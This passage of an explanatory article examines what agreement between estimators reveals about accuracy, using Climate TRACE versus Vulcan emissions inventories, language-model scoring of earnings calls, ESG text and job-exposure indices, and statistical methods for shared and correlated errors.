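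Climate TRACE builds its estimates of road transport emissions up from individual roads. *Machine learning for activity-based road transportation emissions estimation* (Rollend, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes how two neural networks predict the number of vehicles that use each stretch of road on an average day. The first takes a satellite image and a road map and predicts a number of vehicles for every pixel. Each pixel in the free European images that Climate TRACE uses covers ten metres by ten metres, so individual cars aren't visible and the network has to learn what the surroundings of a busy road look like. The second network uses only the road map, including the number of lanes and how the roads connect. During training, it is penalised if the traffic entering a junction doesn't equal the traffic leaving it.

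Rollend and colleagues trained both networks on roadside counts from 14 American cities, which covered less than a tenth of the roads, mainly the big ones. The system averages the two predictions and converts them into emissions. For example, a two-kilometre road with 10,000 vehicles a day carries 7.3 million vehicle-kilometres a year and, at 0.25 kilograms of carbon dioxide per vehicle-kilometre, emits 1,825 tonnes. The emissions per kilometre come from tables of fuel economy and of the mix of cars and lorries, and Climate TRACE used the same national mix for every American city.

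Vulcan starts from county totals. The US Environmental Protection Agency simulates each county's traffic emissions from vehicle registrations, vehicle ages, average speeds and fuel properties, and California submits figures from its own model. Gurney's team adjusts the 2017 totals to later years using each state's fuel consumption, then divides them among the roads in proportion to traffic counts. Small roads have few counts, so the team divides their emissions in proportion to road length.

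Vulcan is therefore an estimate too, and Gurney and colleagues write that it cannot be considered ground truth. They put its uncertainty for road traffic at about ±14%, but at 810 stations where the government counts passing vehicles, Vulcan's emissions were on average within 0.2% of those calculated from the counts. Vulcan's total for all US fossil fuels was also within 1.4% of an estimate from radiocarbon in the air, which works because carbon from fossil fuels contains no radiocarbon. But the radiocarbon comparison covers the whole country and every sector, so it can't show whether Vulcan's traffic emissions for Nashville are right.

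### A correlation of 0.99 and a gap of half

Gurney and colleagues tested two versions of Climate TRACE's city figures, from 2024 and 2025. The versions use different city boundaries, so they cover different numbers of areas. The totals below are for 2021, in millions of tonnes of carbon.

| Version | Urban areas | Climate TRACE | Vulcan | Relative difference in totals | Mean relative difference per area | Correlation |
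|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 599 | 222.7 | 125.7 | +55.7% | +63.1% | 0.99 |
| 2025 | 260 | 113.4 | 232.7 | −69.0% | −70.4% | 0.99 |
| 2025, without scaling factor | 260 | 348.3 | 232.7 | +39.8% | +37.2% | 0.99 |

The researchers calculated each percentage by dividing the difference between the two inventories by their average, not by Vulcan's figure. For the 2025 totals, the difference is −119.3 and the average is 173, which gives −69%. Measured against Vulcan alone, Climate TRACE's total was 51% lower. Northern Arizona University's *Climate scientist finds large errors in Al Gore-founded Climate TRACE* nonetheless describes the city figures as 70% lower on average, and news reports repeated this. Relative to Vulcan alone, the 2024 version was 77% higher.

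These gaps are still very large. In the 2025 version, 258 of the 260 areas fell outside Vulcan's range of uncertainty. The correlation was 0.99 in both versions, even though one was far too high by Vulcan's standard and the other far too low.

Multiplying one set of numbers by a positive constant doesn't change its correlation with another. If Vulcan gives three cities 2, 4 and 10 million tonnes and another inventory gives them 1, 2 and 5, the correlation is exactly 1. Cities also vary enormously in size, so almost any figure that grows with population will be much higher for Los Angeles than for a small town. Vulcan's traffic counts and those that trained Climate TRACE's networks also come from the same federal programme. A low correlation would therefore have been surprising.

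Before the dispute, Rollend and colleagues had used correlations to support the method. In 14 American cities kept out of the training data, their estimates had average correlations of 0.97 and 0.98 with other inventories, including an earlier version of Vulcan. Worldwide, the correlations were 0.74 with EDGAR, a global inventory from the European Commission's research centre, and 0.87 with Carbon Monitor, another inventory. From these, they concluded that the method was highly accurate worldwide. High correlations show that the method can tell large emitters from small ones, but not that its tonnages are right.

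Gurney and colleagues also looked for the sources of the gap by comparing the two inventories' miles driven and emissions per mile. Vulcan doesn't record miles directly, so they reconstructed them from traffic counts and Vulcan's emissions. In the 2024 version, Climate TRACE's miles and emissions per mile were each about a third higher than Vulcan's, which together produce the 77% gap (1.33 × 1.33 ≈ 1.77). Climate TRACE assumed an average car gets 20.9 miles per gallon, while Vulcan's figures implied 27.2.

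In the 2025 version, Climate TRACE's miles were 64% below Vulcan's, and its emissions per mile were still a third above. The higher emissions per mile offset part of the shortfall in miles, so Climate TRACE's total was about half of Vulcan's. If its miles had been only 25% too low, the totals would have matched even though both the miles and the emissions per mile were wrong.

### The scaling factor

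The miles fell so sharply because Climate TRACE multiplied all the predicted traffic by 0.3255 to make its figures consistent with the national road emissions in EDGAR. Without this factor, the predicted miles were only about 12% above Vulcan's in total, though the gap varied widely from city to city. So the neural networks were not the main problem in the 2025 version. Gurney and colleagues call the scaling the main driver of the difference and suggest that it may have been a poor choice.

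Scaling predictions to match a national total is a reasonable way to produce an estimate, because national fuel sales are well recorded and a total based on them is usually more reliable than a sum of predictions for millions of roads. Vulcan also adjusts its figures to match fuel consumption. But if a developer scales one inventory to match another, the agreement between their totals isn't evidence that the scaled inventory is accurate. Suppose EDGAR gives a country 100 tonnes and a model predicts 150, 90 and 60 tonnes for its three regions. The predictions add up to 300, so the developer multiplies each by a third and gets 50, 30 and 20, which add up to 100. The scaled total would also be 100 if the model had predicted 60, 90 and 150, or random positive numbers, because the developer chooses the factor that produces that total.

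Scaling by a single factor also can't change how emissions are distributed among places. Climate TRACE's 260 areas kept the same proportions after scaling, which is why the correlation stayed at 0.99. Any error in EDGAR's total would carry over to the scaled estimates, and users might take the resulting agreement between the two inventories as confirmation.

It isn't clear why the factor was so small. The networks were trained on American cities and may have predicted too much traffic on quiet rural roads or in other countries. A correction for those places would then have cut the estimates for American cities far too much.

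### Climate TRACE's reply

Gavin McCormick, a co-founder of Climate TRACE, first argued that such an error would have shown up in the national total. He told Gizmodo (*This AI-Powered Carbon Emissions Database Has an Embarrassing Error, Study Claims*) that Climate TRACE put US road emissions in 2021 at 1.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with 1.45 billion in the official inventory. But an inventory can have the right national total and still divide it wrongly between cities and the countryside. Gurney and colleagues' figures imply that the 260 areas account for about 57% of the country's road emissions in Vulcan. Climate TRACE's 2025 city figures come to 28% of the same national total.

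Three days after the paper appeared, Climate TRACE (2026) gave a different explanation. It said the researchers had used data from a two-month period when its city figures contained a bug. Version 4.1.0 introduced the bug in late March 2025. Climate TRACE corrected it that May and recorded the fix in its public change log, months before the researchers submitted their paper. It said that since the fix, its city figures had differed from Vulcan's by an average of 6 to 7%, and its county and national figures by no more than 1.4%.

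If this is right, the figure of 70.4% describes a faulty release and not the current inventory. The comparison with Vulcan still exposed a real fault without any measured emissions, because two inventories that differ by a factor of two can't both be right. In its reply, Climate TRACE did not say what the bug was or whether it was the scaling factor, and it did not address the 2024 version, which was 77% above Vulcan before the bug existed. It complained that the researchers hadn't contacted it about their results, but the researchers wrote that its team had not answered several enquiries about which vehicle mix it used.

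The current agreement is harder to interpret than the earlier gap. An average difference of 6 to 7% could mean that nearly every city is close, or that large differences in opposite directions cancel. Three cities at +40%, −25% and +5% also average just under 7%. The interpretation also depends on how the corrected figures came closer to Vulcan's. If better traffic predictions closed the gap, the agreement is some evidence that both inventories are accurate. But if Climate TRACE adjusted its figures to US government statistics like those Vulcan uses, the agreement reflects the shared source.

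Even a close match in the United States would be weak evidence that the estimates are accurate in Lagos or Delhi, because Vulcan does not cover those cities and the networks were trained on American roads. Rollend and colleagues tested their traffic predictions against roadside counts in Paris, Buenos Aires and 26 British cities, and the percentage errors were about as large as in the United States. These tests are better evidence than a match with another inventory because they use actual vehicle counts, but they cover only traffic, not fuel use.

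Other researchers have begun to use Climate TRACE as the reference value. *Emissions Dissonance* (2025) compares the Scope 1 emissions that companies report with Climate TRACE's figures and treats the gaps as evidence of inaccurate reporting. Yet in an earlier comparison of 1,726 American power plants, Gurney's group found a mean relative difference of 50% between Climate TRACE and Vulcan. Climate TRACE had used AI for only about 4% of the facilities and a much rougher method for the rest. So when a company's figure for a plant differs from that of a satellite-based inventory, either could be wrong.

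## Comparisons between language models reading the same text

Carbon inventories can disagree because their makers started from different data. Researchers can rule this out with language models by giving several models the same text and instructions. Any differences between the scores must then come from the models.

Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, compared how seven language models scored earnings calls, the conference calls in which a company's managers answer analysts' questions about its latest results. They collected 1,946 calls that S&P 500 companies held in 2024 and kept only the managers' answers, about 3,900 words per call. The models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored every call on thirteen measures, including sentiment, climate risk, the clarity of the answers and the company's emphasis on integrity.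 Each prompt defined the measure, set a scale and told the model to use only the text provided. Finance researchers often use such scores as data, usually from a single model.

For each measure, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between every pair of models, which shows how similarly the two models ordered the calls. The average over all thirteen measures was 0.52, close to the average of 0.54 between professional ESG agencies, although the agencies' figure is for a different kind of correlation and they collect their own data. Agreement was 0.85 for sentiment and 0.76 for innovation, but only 0.32 for integrity and 0.23 for the specificity ratio.

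### Rules that did not produce agreement

The specificity ratio should have been the easiest measure to agree on. The prompt defined it as the number of names, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, dates and durations, divided by the total number of words, with a name such as "Apple Inc." counting as one item.

The models made different errors in counting both the specific items and the total words. The median count of specific items was 12 for OpenAI's model and 100 for Google's. Estimates of the total word count ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice it, and one model's estimates were almost unrelated to another's. DeepSeek's model estimated the word count by dividing the number of characters by 4.5. When the researchers replaced the models' word counts with the true ones, the average correlation between models rose from 0.23 to 0.47. The remaining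 disagreement came from differences in what the models counted as specific.

The political-risk prompt told the models to score a text 0 if it didn't explicitly mention matters such as elections, sanctions or tariffs. The Anthropic and Alibaba models scored more than 99% of calls 0, while the other five found some political risk in 12% to 42% of them. In a call where managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed how tariffs might affect prices, OpenAI's model gave a score of 0.75. Alibaba's gave 0, even though its written explanation mentioned the tariffs. Boustanifar and Mansouri attribute this to different implicit definitions of political risk, but the prompt lists tariffs as an example, so the 0 looks more like a mistake. Because Boustanifar and Mansouri left the Anthropic and Alibaba models out of their political-risk results, the published agreement of 0.52 doesn't reflect the largest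 disagreement between models.

### Confidence and other possible explanations

Each model also reported its confidence in each score, from 0 to 1. Keeping only the more confident scores lowered the agreement between models. The average correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.48 on calls where both models were at least as confident as usual, and to 0.33 under the strictest definition of confidence. This may be partly because the confident scores varied less. For example, models were most confident about climate risk when they scored it 0, and correlations tend to be low when nearly all scores are 0. Even so, confidence was not very informative. About 30% of all scores came with a confidence of exactly 0.80, and a model's confidence was almost unrelated to how far its score was from the seven models' average.

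Another possible reason for the models' disagreement is that some calls are ambiguous, but Boustanifar and Mansouri found no sign of this. Financial analysts should disagree about ambiguous calls too, yet the calls that divided the models were not followed by more varied earnings forecasts, heavier trading or more volatile share prices.

The models from OpenAI and Mistral, whose training data ended in the same month, agreed no better with each other than with Google's model, whose data ended fifteen months later. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the models disagreed because some had read about the companies' later results during training.

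### How much of a score depends on the text

Suppose model A scores the clarity of two calls at 0.6 and 0.8, and model B scores them at 0.3 and 0.5. Both find the second call clearer by 0.2, but B is stricter by 0.3. If B had scored them at 0.5 and 0.3, the models would disagree about which call was clearer. Boustanifar and Mansouri separated these kinds of disagreement by treating each score as a sum:

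score = overall average + effect of the call + effect of the model + remainder

The effect of the call is what the models' scores for that call have in common. The effect of the model is how generous or strict that model is in general, and the remainder covers its deviations on particular calls, including random noise. The researchers then estimated how much each part contributes to the variance of the scores, which is called its *variance component*. Averaged over the thirteen measures, the call (or transcript) accounted for 34.4% of the variance, the model (or provider) for 33.4% and the remainder for 32.2%. So on average, only about a third of the variation in scores reflects differences between calls that the models agree on.

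Averaging several models' estimates reduces the other two components. If the models' deviations are independent, averaging seven models cuts the variance from those deviations to a seventh of what it is for one model. The reliability of the average is the share of its variance that comes from the calls.

For ranking calls, the models' general strictness doesn't matter, because the same seven models score every call and a strict model lowers all the scores equally. Only the remainder counts as error:

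34.4 / (34.4 + 32.2/7) = 34.4 / 39.0 ≈ 0.88

For the level of the scores, strictness does matter, because a different set of seven models might be stricter or more generous. Both components then count as error, and together they make up 65.6%:

34.4 / (34.4 + 65.6/7) = 34.4 / 43.8 ≈ 0.79

With a single model, the same formulas give 0.52 for ranking and 0.34 for levels.

These calculations use the average components. Boustanifar and Mansouri instead calculated each measure's reliability separately and averaged the results, which gave 0.84 for ranking and 0.72 for levels. These averages are lower because some measures are much less reliable than the average components suggest. The table shows five of the thirteen measures.

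| Measure | Rank correlation | Call | Model | Remainder | Reliability of seven-model ranking | Reliability of seven-model level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 | 74.0% | 9.9% | 16.1% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Uncertainty | 0.64 | 20.9% | 62.3% | 16.9% | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Management clarity | 0.53 | 25.5% | 29.1% | 45.4% | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Integrity | 0.32 | 12.8% | 58.8% | 28.4% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
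| Specificity ratio | 0.23 | 3.9% | 68.3% | 27.9% | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Average of all thirteen | 0.52 | 34.4% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 0.84 | 0.72 |

Ten of the thirteen measures reach a reliability of 0.80 for ranking, a demanding but conventional standard, and only five reach it for levels. The seven models' average uncertainty scores rank calls consistently, but the scores depend heavily on which models are included. A researcher who flagged every call with an uncertainty score above 0.5 would flag very different numbers of calls with different models.

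The average can be highly reliable but inaccurate, because the call component also contains any error the models share. Suppose all seven models tend to score long answers as clearer, whether or not they are. This raises or lowers the scores of the same calls for every model, so the calculation attributes the effect to the calls. If it made up 10 of the 34.4 points, the reliability of the ranking would still be 0.88, but only 24.4/39.0, or 63%, of the variation in the average would reflect clarity. Adding more models would bring the reliability closer to 1 without reducing the shared error.

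When rating sentiment, the models agree very well with one another, but their average has a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the traditional measure, which counts positive and negative words from a fixed list. The word list is crude and the models may well be better, but their agreement with one another doesn't show that they are.

### Effects on research results

Boustanifar and Mansouri also tested whether the choice of model would change the conclusions of a typical study. They related each model's scores to the company's share price movement on the day of the call and the next day, adjusted for the market and other common factors. For climate risk, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a return 0.4 percentage points lower using Alibaba's model and 0.2 points higher using Mistral's. Only Alibaba's result was statistically significant. The results for sentiment were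 more consistent, with a significant positive association for every model, ranging from 0.9 to 1.4 points.

They conclude that three researchers using different models could find a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect for the same measure. Their results don't quite support this, because no measure had a significant positive effect with one model and a significant negative effect with another. Most of the sign changes were between estimates that were not significantly different from zero. The greater danger is probably that a researcher tries several models and publishes the one that gives a significant result. For climate risk, only one of the seven models gave a significant result.

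### Four models and ten Japanese firms

There is much less evidence for ESG text. *Limited Marginal Benefit of Reasoning-Heavy LLM Deployment in ESG Narrative Scoring* (Kokubu, 2026) had models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek score the sustainability disclosures of ten Japanese companies from 1 to 5. The models rated how explicit the emission targets were, how well the company tracked its progress, and how closely it followed external standards. Each model received the same 20 to 30 extracts per company, so the scores did not depend on how well it could find the relevant passages.

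The average rank correlation between models was 0.71. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large gaps more than small ones, averaged only 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Yet OpenAI's model gave the same score as another model in 64% of comparisons, and differed by two points in only 2%.

Kappa is low here partly because the scores are bunched together. They averaged 4.35 out of 5, and when nearly every company gets a 4 or a 5, two raters will often agree by chance. DeepSeek's model also gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the other models did, which affects kappa much more than it affects the ranking.

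With only ten companies, a rank correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, which is far too wide a range to settle the question. Kokubu ran each model only once, so the results can't separate differences between models from a model's own variation between runs. At least one published figure must be wrong. The paper gives Toyota an average of 5.00, which is possible only if all four models gave it full marks on everything, but it also lists some disagreement between models about Toyota.

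Kokubu's main question was whether a model that reasons at length before answering gives better scores. OpenAI's model, which reasons this way, cost 5.6 times as much as the other three together, but its scores were similar to theirs. Kokubu therefore recommends averaging the scores of cheaper models and having a human review a company when the models disagree strongly. This would catch some mistakes, but not those that all the models make. The scores also cover only what companies write, so a company that published detailed targets and ignored them could still get a 5.

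### Scores of jobs' exposure to AI

Many researchers also use language models to score how exposed jobs are to AI. The most widely used index, which a team led by OpenAI researchers published in 2023, rates each task in an occupation by whether a language model could halve the time it takes without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could do this, 0.5 if the chatbot would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average of its tasks' scores.

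Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same instructions and tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. The estimated effect of AI on employment across American counties also depended on the model. It was significantly negative with one model's scores and positive but not significant with another's. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin describes this as one model predicting job losses and another job gains, which overstates the second result.

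*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yin and colleagues' models gave stable results for purely physical and purely linguistic work. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that combine thinking with physical tasks.

Including many easy cases in a comparison can therefore make models seem to agree more than they do. In the invented example below, two models score eight jobs from 0 to 100.

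| Job | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 0 | 0 |
| Stonemason | 0 | 0 |
| Roofer | 0 | 0 |
| Cleaner | 0 | 0 |
| Paralegal | 50 | 50 |
| Editor | 50 | 70 |
| Accountant | 70 | 50 |
| Translator | 70 | 70 |

The correlation over all eight jobs is 0.95. Among the four desk jobs it is exactly 0, so A's score for a desk job does not help predict B's. The high overall correlation shows only that both models distinguish manual jobs, such as roofer, from desk jobs, such as translator. The emissions inventories for American cities correlated at 0.99 for a similar reason.

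*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) scores 17,951 tasks from the US Department of Labor's occupational database on how easily developers could train AI to do them by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives a reward for good results. The scoring model first decided whether each task required a physical body. Tasks it judged to need one, about 44% of the total, scored 0. The model rated the remaining tasks on eight qualities, such as how easily someone could check the result, and the researchers converted the average to a scale from 0 to 100.

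The researchers built the index three times, with models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Z.ai. Each version had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 with the 2023 index across occupations. When the researchers left out the tasks the scoring model had judged physical, the correlations fell to between 0.38 and 0.43. They also compared the version built with Google's model to the labels people had assigned for the 2023 index, and that correlation fell from 0.85 to −0.10 when they left out the same tasks.

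The lower figures don't prove that either index is wrong, because the two indices measure different things. It is hard to train a model to do a physicist's or an editor's work alone, because the quality of that work is hard to check automatically, but an AI system may still save them a lot of time. Removing all the zeros also narrows the range of scores, which usually lowers a correlation. But the 0.91 correlation clearly depends a lot on including physical work. The lower figures are more useful for choosing between retraining programmes for accountants and for editors, because neither job is physical.

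The three models also agreed closely with one another, with correlations of about 0.97 for occupations and 0.87 to 0.90 for individual tasks. Physical tasks raise these correlations too. The published averages imply that the split between physical and digital tasks accounts for about 80% of the variation in the task scores of Google's model. Two models that made the same split and then gave the digital tasks unrelated scores would still correlate at about 0.8. The observed correlations are higher, so the models do agree to some extent about digital tasks, but the paper doesn't give a separate figure for them.

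Agreement on ranking also doesn't settle how many people count as exposed. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) scored tasks with seven openly available models, whose average scores ranged from 0.205 to 0.369. Adding news and research passages, facts about each workplace and instructions to break the task into steps reduced the number of Americans in occupations scoring above 0.5 from 69.0 million to 39.0 million, but changed the models' ability to rank tasks much less.

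Some of the remaining difference depends on how much credit to give tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software or image understanding. This is a matter of definition that better models cannot settle. When Mouchel and colleagues raised the credit from none to full, the number of workers scoring above 0.5 rose from 13.9 million to 48.7 million on their index and from 5.5 million to 74.1 million on the 2023 index.

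Some researchers respond to differences in level by averaging the models' scores. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), for instance, describes scoring each task with eight models and using the mean. This makes the result depend less on any one model, but a different set of eight could still give a higher or lower average. Adding related models also reduces this dependence less than adding unrelated ones would. Three of Mouchel and colleagues' seven models, for example, build on Alibaba's Qwen family.

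### Whether newer models agree more

Boustanifar and Mansouri's main results come from small, cheap models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are well behind current ones. They repeated part of the study on 250 calls with newer OpenAI and Google models released by September 2026. The table shows the rank correlation between the two companies' models.

| Measure | Older models | Newer models |
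|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Management clarity | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Specificity ratio | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The specificity ratio improved most. It is also the only measure with something close to a ground truth, because ordinary software can apply the counting rule. The correlation with the software's results rose from 0.52 to 0.57 for OpenAI's model and from 0.44 to 0.65 for Google's, so the newer models were more accurate and also agreed more with each other. Their word counts were still as low as half the true number. The researchers gave the models no tools, and a model that could run a short program would have counted the words exactly.

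For management clarity, the newer models agreed slightly more with each other but came no closer to the traditional measure of evasive language, with which both correlate at about 0.1. So we can't tell from the higher agreement whether they judge clarity better. The test also covered models from only two companies, whose older models had already agreed more than the average pair, so the result may not apply to the models that disagreed most.

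Newer models also seem to agree more about job exposure. The average scores in Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's three versions were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100, a far smaller gap than the 3.6-fold difference Yin and colleagues found with older models. But the instructions changed too. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink had their models settle the physical question first and justify each of eight ratings in writing, while Yin and colleagues used the 2023 labels. Running the newer models with the 2023 instructions would show how much of the closer agreement came from the models.

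## What agreement can prove in theory

Psychologists, medical statisticians and geophysicists also often lack a perfect measurement to check against, and they have studied for decades when agreement reflects accuracy. Their methods for inferring accuracy from agreement all rely on assumptions about how the errors are related, and the estimates alone can't fully test those assumptions.

### The parts of an estimate

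The steel example split each estimate into the truth, a shared error and an independent error. It helps to add a fourth part, the *provider bias*, which is the amount by which one provider is too high or too low on every item:

estimate = true value + shared error + provider bias + independent error

For example, some language models are generally strict when they score earnings calls. The independent error is the rest, which varies unpredictably from item to item and provider to provider.

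Averaging several providers' estimates of the same purchase does not reduce the error they share, as the steel example showed. It does reduce their independent errors, which scatter around zero, so that their average shrinks with the square root of the number of providers. If one provider's independent error is typically 20 tonnes, averaging 4 providers reduces it to about 10 tonnes, and averaging 100 reduces it to about 2. If 100 providers with no biases of their own had the steel example's shared error, their average would be very close to 100 tonnes instead of the correct 180, and the narrow margin of error would make the wrong figure look reliable.

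Providers' biases may partly cancel if some estimate too high and others too low, but nothing guarantees this. Asking the same providers about more purchases doesn't help, because each repeats its bias. So averaging reliably removes only the independent error.

### Why the scores can't reveal the shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone can't separate the true value from the shared error. They study panels of AI judges, which are language models that score other models' answers, but the argument applies to any estimators. Any explanation of a set of scores can be changed by adding some amount to an item's true value and subtracting the same amount from its shared error. Every score stays the same, so the scores can't show which explanation is correct.

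For example, three agencies might score Firm A at 68, 70 and 72, and Firm B at 48, 50 and 52. Perhaps A's true performance is 70 and B's is 50, and the agencies have no shared error. Or perhaps both firms' true performance is 50, and all three agencies give A 20 points too many because it publishes longer reports. Both explanations fit all six scores, and both would still fit if a hundred more agencies gave similar scores.

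*Structural and statistical properties of the collocation technique for error characterization* (Zwieback, Scipal and colleagues, 2012) makes the same point about scientific instruments. Five perfect sensors all give the same reading, but so do five faulty sensors whose errors are perfectly correlated, and nobody can tell from the readings alone which case they have.

The problem is just as severe for yes-or-no labels. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) considers several language models that label items for some property, such as whether an online post is toxic. It shows that without any limit on how the models' errors depend on one another, a researcher can learn nothing from the labels about the true share of items with that property. Suppose every model labels the same 30% of posts toxic. The models may be right, or they may all be reacting to swear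 words that are equally common in toxic and harmless posts. In the second case the labels carry no information about toxicity, and the true share could be anything from 0 to 100%.

Assuming that toxic posts are labeled "toxic" at least as often as harmless ones doesn't help, because the two groups could still get that label equally often. Chen and colleagues also show that, as a result, a method that always gives a single interval, and whose interval contains the true share at least 95% of the time, must give the useless interval from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

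Outside information changes this. Suppose a separate check has shown that a model catches at least 80% of toxic posts and correctly clears at least 90% of harmless ones. If the model labels 30% of posts toxic, the limits are:

- lowest possible share = (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.90 ≈ 22%
- highest possible share = 0.30 / 0.80 = 37.5%

These limits hold regardless of any dependence between the models. Limits for several models together can be tighter, and they vary with which models agree as well as how many. In Chen and colleagues' test on toxicity labels from three models, using each model's accuracy made the range about half as wide as counting votes did. But someone first has to measure the 80% and 90% accuracies on posts whose true labels are known.

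### The effective number of estimators

When errors are partly shared, a panel of estimators is worth fewer independent estimators than it contains. If *k* estimators have errors of equal variance, and any two of their errors have a correlation of *r*, then:

variance of the average's error = (variance of one error) × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

With independent errors, *r* is 0 and the variance falls to 1/*k* of its original size. With correlated errors, the average is only as good as that of a smaller number of independent estimators:

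effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

| Number of estimators | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 12 | 12 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.11 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand estimators are equivalent to at most two independent ones. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies the formula to panels such as hiring committees and juries of language models. If twelve evaluators have biases that correlate at 0.9, perhaps because they had the same training, averaging their verdicts reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. The random variation in their average falls to 0.29 of one evaluator's, so the panel's verdicts are much more consistent than one member's but almost as biased.

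The correlation in the formula is between the errors, not between the estimates. Three perfect estimators would give identical estimates, but that would not be a reason to count them as one. Calculating the errors requires the true values or a good substitute. For instance, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used reference labels to calculate that nine AI judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones.

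The substitute can also distort the result. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in a reference value look exactly like an error that all the estimators share. Suppose twelve estimators have independent errors with variance 1, and a researcher calculates those errors by subtracting a reference value whose own error also has variance 1. The reference value's error enters all twelve differences, so the estimators' errors appear to correlate at 0.5, and the effective number of estimators appears to be 1.8 instead of 12. Afrin and Shihab propose using two reference values with independent errors, ideally from different sources, such as an exact calculation and a judge outside the panel.

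They also show why disagreement is a poor guide to error. In the invented example below, each panel has ten estimators, and every estimator is equally accurate on its own. Disagreement is the average squared distance between an estimate and the panel's mean.

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the shared error | 0.9 | 0 |
| Variance of each independent error | 0.1 | 1 |
| Error variance of one estimator | 1 | 1 |
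| Disagreement within the panel | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Error variance of the panel's average | 0.91 | 0.1 |

Panel 2 disagrees ten times as much as Panel 1, but the error variance of its average is about a ninth as large.

### Inferring error rates from labels

Statisticians get around these limits by making an assumption, usually that estimators' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. The best-known method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to know how often each observer made mistakes in recording facts about patients when nobody knew the correct entries. Their method works in steps:

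1. Guess the true answer for each patient, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each observer's answers with the guesses to estimate that observer's error rates.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible true answer, giving more weight to observers with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The result can differ from the majority answer. Suppose observer A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are right 60% of the time. A answers yes, and B and C answer no. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds of yes are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4, so the probability of yes is 80%. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method for combining labels from several language models that make different kinds of mistakes.

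The method fails badly if two of the models make the same mistakes. Suppose A is still right 90% of the time, B is right 70% of the time, and C is a copy of B. B and C always agree, so the majority answer is always theirs, and step 2 gives them both an estimated error rate of zero. A agrees with B only when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time, so A gets an estimated error rate of 34%. Repeating the steps changes nothing. The best model ends up with the highest estimated error rate, and its answers don't affect the final labels.

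Language models are not exact copies of one another, but weaker dependence can also cause serious errors, as Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) show in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. In one of their three-judge examples, a calculation that assumes independence favours the wrong label with near certainty, even though it uses each judge's correct error rate.

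They also prove that adding judges may not help. In one of their models, the judges vote almost as a bloc on items that have a property, and the bloc is sometimes wrong. On other items the votes are scattered. Each judge is right more often than not, but when the bloc is wrong, a method that assumes independence treats the vote as overwhelming evidence for the wrong answer, however many judges there are. A method that accounts for this voting pattern can use the bloc vote as a sign that the item has the property, even when the judges vote that it doesn't. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their own method of this kind with six language models on three labelling tasks, and it beat the standard methods.

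This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, because the newer method assumes a particular form of dependence, in which judges influence one another's votes in pairs. If the real dependence has a different form, the better results may not carry over.

### Two tests and two populations

Doctors often have to judge a new diagnostic test against an older one that also makes mistakes. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) describes a way to do this without knowing who is ill. Both tests are given to everyone in two populations with different shares of ill people.

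The method works because it has as many equations as unknowns. In each population, people fall into four groups, depending on whether both tests are positive, both are negative, or only one or the other is positive. The four shares sum to 1, so each population gives three independent equations, and two populations give six. The six unknowns are each test's rates of false positives and false negatives, and the share of ill people in each population. The equations always have a second solution, in which the ill and the healthy swap places, but Hui and Walter rule it out by assuming that the standard test is better than chance.

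They tried the method on two tests for tuberculosis, using results for 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated that the standard test missed 3.4% of cases and the new one 3.1%. The researchers who collected the sanatorium data had also calculated these rates directly, from 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, and found similar rates of 3.0% and 3.3%.

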